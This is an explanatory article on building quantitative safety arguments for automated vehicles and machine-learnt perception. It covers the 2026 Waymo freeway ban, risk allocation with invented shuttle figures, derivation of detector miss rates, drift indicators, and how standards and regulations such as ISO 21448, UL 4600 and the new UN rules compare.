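On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to Paoletto, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents involved no collisions or injuries. It also stopped driving on freeways in its other markets. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, this was the second time that year that Waymo's freeway rides in California had stopped.

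Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* describes 13 earlier entries into closed freeway work zones, six in Phoenix and seven in the Bay Area. In Phoenix, the cars had failed to recognise signs closing the ramps. In some of the Bay Area cases, the software had prioritised avoiding other road hazards. Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars to fix the fault, as ABC7 News' *10 freeway closure* reports, but the department found that its cars were still entering construction zones despite the corrective measures.

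Waymo's comparison with human drivers does not conflict with the ban, because it excludes freeways. Including them would not have revealed the danger to road workers either, because an entry without a collision adds miles to the record but no crashes. If each entry had a 1 per cent chance of seriously injuring a worker, a figure chosen only for illustration, the 16 entries described here would have an 85 per cent chance (0.99¹⁶) of seriously injuring nobody.

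## Setting targets and building the safety argument

A developer who can calculate or bound an accident rate must still show that the rate is low enough and that the evidence for each component supports the claim about the whole vehicle. Engineers usually start by choosing a tolerable risk for the whole system. They then divide it among the hazards and turn each share into a limit they can test on a component.

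### One needless stop every 20 km

Suppose the operator of the driverless shuttle, whose numbers are all invented, will tolerate a total of 10⁻⁷ injuries per km from missed pedestrians and needless stops. With its monitor, the shuttle already causes 5 × 10⁻⁸ injuries per km by missing pedestrians. One needless stop in a million injures someone, so:

Needless stops allowed = (10⁻⁷ − 5 × 10⁻⁸) / 10⁻⁶ = 0.05 per km, or one every 20 km

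The shuttle stopped needlessly once every 10 km when its false alarms came in bursts of ten, and the engineer has to halve that to one stop every 20 km. At 1,000 checks per km, the false positive rate can be at most 0.05 per cent if the bursts stay the same length, or 0.005 per cent if false alarms are independent.

The other half of the allowance limits the detector and the monitor together:

Injuries from misses = pedestrians per km × detector's miss rate × share of misses the monitor does not catch × chance of injury

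A pedestrian steps out once per 1,000 km and half of the uncaught misses injure someone, so the detector's miss rate multiplied by the monitor's failure rate must not exceed 1 in 10,000. The present detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and the monitor fails to catch 10 per cent of those misses, which just meets the limit. A cheaper detector that missed 1 in 500 would need a monitor that caught at least 95 per cent of its misses. The engineer would have to measure that rate on the cheaper detector's own misses, because a monitor that works well with one detector may not catch another's errors.

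This division leaves nothing for the brakes, the doors or any other source of injury. If the same total has to cover them, the limit on needless stops becomes stricter:

| Injuries per km reserved for other faults | Left for needless stops | Needless stops allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | One every 20 km |
| 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | One every 33 km |
| 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | One every 100 km |

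A limit on needless stops is easier to test than a limit on injuries. A planned test of 340 km with no more than 10 needless stops would support the limit of one every 20 km with 95 per cent confidence, whereas testing the limit on injuries would take at least 30 million km. But the engineer still has to justify the assumption that only one needless stop in a million injures someone. Confirming this rate on the road would take 3 million needless stops without an injury, or 60 million km at one stop every 20 km. Better evidence might come from the injury records of city buses that brake equally hard.

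When an engineer divides a target among operating conditions, the average of the conditions' limits, weighted by how often each condition occurs, must also stay within the overall target. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, use the example of an aircraft that steers itself while taxiing, with a limit of one runway overrun per million taxi operations. For a condition that accounts for 10 per cent of operations, they set a limit of one overrun per 100,000 operations in that condition. A million taxi operations include 100,000 of these, so this condition alone could use up the whole allowance. If ten such conditions had the same limit, the aircraft could overrun ten times per million operations without exceeding the limit for any condition.

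### From a safety objective to a miss rate per image

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives a limit on how often a neural network may miss "No Entry" signs while an aircraft is taxiing. The system warns the pilots when the network detects a sign. Aviation guidance ties the acceptable probability of a failure to its severity, and allows one minor failure, such as a missing warning, per 1,000 flight hours. From this, an earlier safety assessment set a limit for missed signs of 4 in 10,000 flights. An aircraft passes two signs per flight on average, so Pai uses a limit of 2 in 10,000 for each taxi operation.

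The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least 6. The system therefore fails when the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If m is the miss rate per image and misses are independent:

Chance of failure = sum, for i from 7 to 12, of (ways to choose i images from 12) × mⁱ × (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ

The failure probability equals 2 in 10,000 when the false negative rate, m, is about 12.4 per cent. Pai sets the limit for m at 10 per cent, which gives a failure probability of 0.5 in 10,000. Here, a false negative rate of 10 per cent has a known relation to the safety objective, though it might look poor in a comparison of detectors.

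That relation assumes that successive images of a sign are independent, and Pai acknowledges that they are not. He uses the assumption to set the requirement but says developers must not rely on it when checking whether the network complies. If a network's misses all fell on the same approaches, a miss rate of 10 per cent per image would mean failure on 10 per cent of approaches, which is 500 times the limit.

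Pai calculates that about 26,400 independent images are enough to measure the error rate per image to within 1.2 percentage points. Checking the limit per approach directly would require 15,000 independent approaches without a failure. The derivation leaves out false alarms, which Pai says makes the present requirements too optimistic.

### How a weakness in a model becomes a failure

A limit on a detector's error rate doesn't show what would bring the rate down. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, traces each failure back to its cause. For a missed pedestrian, the chain might be:

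1. **Cause:** the training set has few images with a low sun.
2. **Insufficiency:** the model has not learned to recognise people against a bright background.
3. **Triggering condition:** the car meets a pedestrian in low sun.
4. **Error:** the detector reports an empty road.
5. **Failure:** no check during operation catches the error, and the car does not brake.

The developer can break the chain at several points, by collecting more images, adding radar or keeping the car parked in low sun. They need evidence that each measure would break this chain. For example, more training images taken at night might improve overall accuracy without helping in low sun.

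The model connects these measures to an acceptance criterion, which is the lowest acceptable probability that the system meets its safety guarantees when certain assumptions hold. A guarantee might be that the detector finds every nearby pedestrian within a set number of images, and an assumption might be that the lens is clean. The calculation then excludes encounters with a dirty lens. A car could meet the criterion and still be dangerous if its lens is often dirty, so the developer has to show separately that the assumptions hold in service.

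Burton groups the evidence into four categories:

| Category | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Direct measurement of the failure rate | Share of test encounters in which the system missed the pedestrian |
| Tests of the model's weaknesses | Whether misses come in runs, or cluster in certain conditions |
| Measures during operation | Share of the detector's misses that a comparison with radar catches |
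| Measures during design | A more balanced training set, or a narrower operational design domain |

The developer sets a validation target for each measurement and argues that the system meets its acceptance criterion if the measurements meet their targets. Meeting the targets does not guarantee that the system meets the criterion. Burton calls the step from one to the other a "leap of faith" and advises choosing evidence that makes it as small as possible.

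The categories also affect one another. Filters can remove many false positives during operation, but some kinds of miss may have no effective check. A developer might therefore train the detector to miss less, even if it produces more false positives. The safety argument then has to include the delay the filter adds, as Uber's suppressed braking in Tempe showed.

Some uncertainty remains even when a system meets every target. Nobody can fully describe how often each situation occurs on the road, so Burton treats any measured failure rate as an approximation. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) examine the causes of uncertainty in safety arguments in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for a 2026 symposium. They find gaps between the assurance available for AI-based autonomous systems and the assurance available for conventional safety-critical systems.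 They propose several extensions to conventional methods and expect that combining them would narrow the gaps, but not necessarily close them.

### One argument from claim to evidence

The shuttle's safety case might include this argument:

| | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On this route, missed pedestrians and needless stops injure at most one person per 10 million km | Sum of claims 2 and 3 |
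| 2 | Missed pedestrians account for at most half of that | Product of 2a to 2d |
| 2a | A pedestrian steps out at most once per 1,000 km | Operational profile from route logs |
| 2b | The detector misses at most 1 in 1,000 of them | False negative rate per encounter, weighted by condition |
| 2c | The monitor catches at least 90% of those misses in time | Closed-loop tests with and without the monitor |
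| 2d | At most half of the uncaught misses injure someone | Accident data for the shuttle's speed |
| 3 | Needless stops account for at most the other half | Product of 3a and 3b |
| 3a | The shuttle stops needlessly at most once every 20 km | False alarms on ordinary journeys, grouped into stops |
| 3b | At most one such stop in a million injures someone | Injury records from similar vehicles |
| 4 | The tests include the conditions that matter on this route | Hazard analysis and scenario coverage |

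Coverage appears only in claim 4, which helps to justify applying the test results to the route. The multiplication includes no coverage figure. Error rates support claims 2b and 3a. The operator could also check an assurance measure during each trip, such as the probability that the shuttle is within its lane.

An assessor looks for reasons a claim might not hold, which Bloomfield and colleagues call defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. For example, a log in which the detector missed 3 of 500 children would count against claim 2b. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, such as learning that the developer recorded all the test journeys in summer. The detector might still miss only 1 in 1,000 pedestrians in winter, but those journeys don't show that.

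The developer can answer the second defeater with winter tests or by restricting the claim to summer. An assessor should also check whether the claims fit together. Claim 2c has to refer to the misses in 2b, so a monitor that catches 90 per cent of artificially blurred images would not support 2c if low sun causes the detector's real misses.

### What counts as safe enough

The shuttle example took the limit of 10⁻⁷ as given, but a real operator would have to justify it. One common criterion is that an automated vehicle should be no worse than a human driver. Another is a positive risk balance, meaning that using the vehicle leads to less harm overall than not using it. A third is the absence of unreasonable risk, which also depends on what the developer could reasonably have done to make the vehicle safer.

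These criteria can give different answers. Suppose average drivers injure 100 people per 100 million km, and careful and competent drivers injure 60:

| Invented vehicle | Injuries per 100 million km | No worse than a careful and competent driver? | Positive risk balance? | Free from unreasonable risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces average drivers | 80 | No | Yes | Depends on what else the developer could do |
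| Replaces average drivers, but injures twice as many pedestrians as they do | 50 | Yes, overall | Yes, overall | Doubtful |
| Has a known fault that a cheap update would fix | 50 | Yes | Yes, if it replaces average drivers | No |
| Mostly replaces journeys by train | 50 | Yes | Probably not | Depends on what else the developer could do |

A comparison with human drivers also requires deciding which drivers to include. The UK government's 2026 consultation, *Automated vehicles*, lists three options the Law Commissions considered: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. The draft principles adopt the first. The government considers this stricter than the average-driver standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted.

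Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the principles must also aim to make roads safer than they would otherwise be, which is a form of positive risk balance. The draft adds that automated vehicles should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group. The second vehicle in the table might fail this test despite its low total.

The draft contains no numerical target. The government reasons that the first British fleets will be too small to provide statistically significant results, that police collision records are unreliable in some areas, and that accident figures arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle. It proposes instead to assess how vehicles behave, such as whether they anticipate hazards and adapt to the weather, and expects vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers to be as safe as those drivers.

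That expectation is open to challenge, because an examiner who watches a car handle a hundred junctions is unlikely to see a failure that occurs once in a million km. The Act therefore also requires the government to monitor the fleet and report on it every year.

Under the draft, any crash statistics a developer uses should come from comparable places and from drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. Waymo found that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than ordinary drivers in American cities. That comparison alone would therefore not show that a car in Leeds matched a careful and competent British driver.

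### What standards and rules ask for

Several standards and rules now require a structured safety argument, but they apply to different products and have different legal force.

| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Hazards in road vehicles that arise from limited performance instead of a breakdown | International standard, published in 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | The safety of AI components in road vehicles | Publicly available specification, published in December 2024 |
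| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | American standard, first published in 2020 |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Machine learning in European aviation | Guidance, published in March 2024 |
| UN rules on automated driving | Approval and oversight of automated driving systems | Adopted in June 2026 |
| UK statement of safety principles | Authorisation of self-driving vehicles in Great Britain | Draft, published in June 2026 |

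Burton explains that ISO 21448 requires developers to set quantitative acceptance criteria and validation targets for each safety goal. They can then divide these among subsystems such as perception. Burton also proposed that new standards should include a causal model like his, at a time when ISO/PAS 8800 was still in preparation.

According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), a valid argument in UL 4600 needs evidence for every claim, and that evidence must rest on objective data. A 95 per cent coverage figure could be objective and still fail to support a claim about injuries, so the assessor has to check both the figure and whether it supports the claim.

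The concept paper from EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, proposes relating safety objectives to a trained model's performance. Pai found that it does not explain how to derive one from the other, a gap his runway-sign method addresses. In 2025 he reported that two committees that include regulators were preparing an industry standard but had not yet published it.

The UN's vehicle forum adopted global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. They also need an audited system for managing safety throughout a vehicle's life, and must show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible (UN News, 2026).

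In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explains that the rules rely more on the safety case and monitoring in service than on tests with pass marks. This suits systems that can pass a fixed test and still fail elsewhere, but it leaves more to the approving authority's judgement. Officials were therefore drafting guidance on how to interpret the rules and what evidence to provide. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) scheduled this guidance for a meeting in September.

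One of the two UN instruments is a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and the UK consultation gave early 2027 as the expected date for it to come into force. The other is a global technical regulation, which each participating country has to put into effect through its own rules, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. The FIA, an international motoring federation, welcomed both in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but cautioned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

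The British principles are at an earlier stage. The government took comments until 9 September 2026, according to *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) reports that the final version is due to go before Parliament in 2027.

### Checking for drift in service

Regulators approve a system based on evidence gathered before it enters service, but the way people operate it can change afterwards. Denney and Pai are concerned with practical drift, in which operators gradually relax safety measures to improve performance. Each change seems harmless because no accident follows, but the system may no longer be as safe as it was when the regulator approved it.

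Operators can use safety performance indicators to detect drift. An indicator combines a measurement, a threshold and a period of use, as in "no more than one runway overrun in a million taxi operations". Overruns are too rare to give early warning, so operators also need indicators for the safety measures that prevent them.

Denney and Pai demonstrate this with invented figures for the taxiing aircraft. When a neural network can no longer see the runway markings, a backup is supposed to disconnect it. The backup worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, or 75 per cent. The operator then delays the disconnection so that aircraft spend less time on the runway, and the backup fails to meet its original requirement in 4 of the next 10 taxi operations. Denney and Pai combine the old and new results:

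Backup success rate = (24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 71.4%

Before deployment, they estimated that the markings would be obscured in 5 per cent of operations, a figure with the same weight as 10 cases in 200. They add the four new cases:

Chance of obscured markings = (10 + 4) / (200 + 10) = 6.7%

In their risk model, the probability of an overrun then rises from 16 to 24 per million operations. Dividing the new probability by the approved baseline gives a risk ratio of 1.49. The aircraft stays in the broad "low" risk category, so an operator who looked only at the category would not notice the increase.

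The operator then also delays emergency braking. The probability of an overrun rises to 240 per million, which is 15 times the baseline and breaches the approved level of safety. Even at that risk, the aircraft would have a 79 per cent chance of completing 1,000 operations without an overrun. The risk ratio can therefore show a problem long before it appears in the accident record.

The calculation is inconsistent because it counts the backup as having worked in the six operations without a failure, but assumes that the markings were obscured only in the other four. If the markings were clear in those six, the backup was needed only four times and failed each time, so its success rate is 24 / 36, or 67 per cent. If the markings were obscured in all ten operations, the chance of obscured markings is 20 / 210, or 9.5 per cent. Multiplying the increases in the two inputs shows that risk increases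 by a factor of about 1.5 with the published figures, 1.8 with the first correction and 2.2 with the second. An operator should therefore record how often a safety measure was needed as well as how often it failed.

Thresholds also need care, because a system can breach them by chance. Denney and Pai set the indicator for the backup at no more than two failures in ten operations. A backup that still worked 75 per cent of the time would exceed this limit in 47 per cent of ten-operation periods, and would fail four or more times in 22 per cent of them. A breach after ten operations is therefore a reason to investigate, but weak evidence that the backup has got worse. A longer period would produce fewer false alarms but take longer to reveal a real decline.

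A risk ratio also measures only how far the risk has moved from the baseline, so it can be 1 even if the approved risk was too high from the start. Denney and Pai's baseline of 16 overruns per million operations is above the limits of one per million and one per 100,000 in their other examples, although they assume for the calculation that it is acceptable.

### Whether the numbers create false confidence

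Critics of quantified safety arguments can object that a figure such as 10⁻⁷ injuries per km looks like a measurement even when several of its inputs are guesses. Aviation practice gives some support to this objection. Pai explains that engineers set failure probabilities for aircraft hardware but deliberately avoid doing so for software. Instead, they require a more rigorous software development process the more serious a failure would be.

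The shuttle's calculated risk is 10⁻⁷ injuries per km if one needless stop in a million injures someone. If the true injury rate per needless stop could be anywhere from one in 5 million to one in 200,000, the risk could be anywhere from 0.6 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁷ injuries per km. A safety case that reported only 10⁻⁷ would hide the possibility that the shuttle's risk is three times its limit.

The argument itself may also be wrong. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the developer has overlooked a hazard and the real injury rate is 10⁻⁵ per km:

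Expected injury rate = 0.95 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.05 × 10⁻⁵ = 6 × 10⁻⁷ per km

This result is six times the limit, mostly because of doubt about the safety argument. Halving that doubt would lower the result to 3.5 × 10⁻⁷, while making the detector and monitor ten times safer would lower it only to 5.1 × 10⁻⁷.

Leaving out the numbers would not remove these problems, because an operator who puts the shuttle on the road accepts some rate of injury whether or not anyone writes it down. A rigorous process is also weaker evidence of safety for a trained network than for ordinary software, because reviewers cannot trace the network's behaviour back to written requirements. Burton therefore expects safety arguments for machine learning to need statistics about the failures that remain.

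Although the 5 per cent is a guess, the calculation with the overlooked hazard suggests that the developer should spend the next month looking for missing hazards instead of refining the detector. The numbers are most useful when the safety case gives their ranges, separates measurements from judgements, and treats meeting the limit as necessary but not sufficient for approval.

### Common faults in a claim based on metrics

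An assessor can find many faults without rerunning any tests:

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The rate uses the wrong unit | The hazard concerns encounters, but the evidence gives errors per image and no data on runs of errors |
| The error rates come from different settings | The detection rate and false alarm rate have different thresholds, or none stated |
| The argument omits harm from the response to alarms | The risk calculation has no term for needless stops |
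| The limits add up to more than the total | The limits for each condition, weighted by use, exceed the limit for the system |
| The test mix differs from real use | Every condition has the same number of test cases, and nobody has reweighted the results |
| An unobserved error counts as impossible | A probability is exactly zero, with no upper bound |
| The evidence belongs to another version | The model in the test report is not the one in the vehicle |
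| The developer chose the target after the test | The acceptance criterion has a later date than the results |
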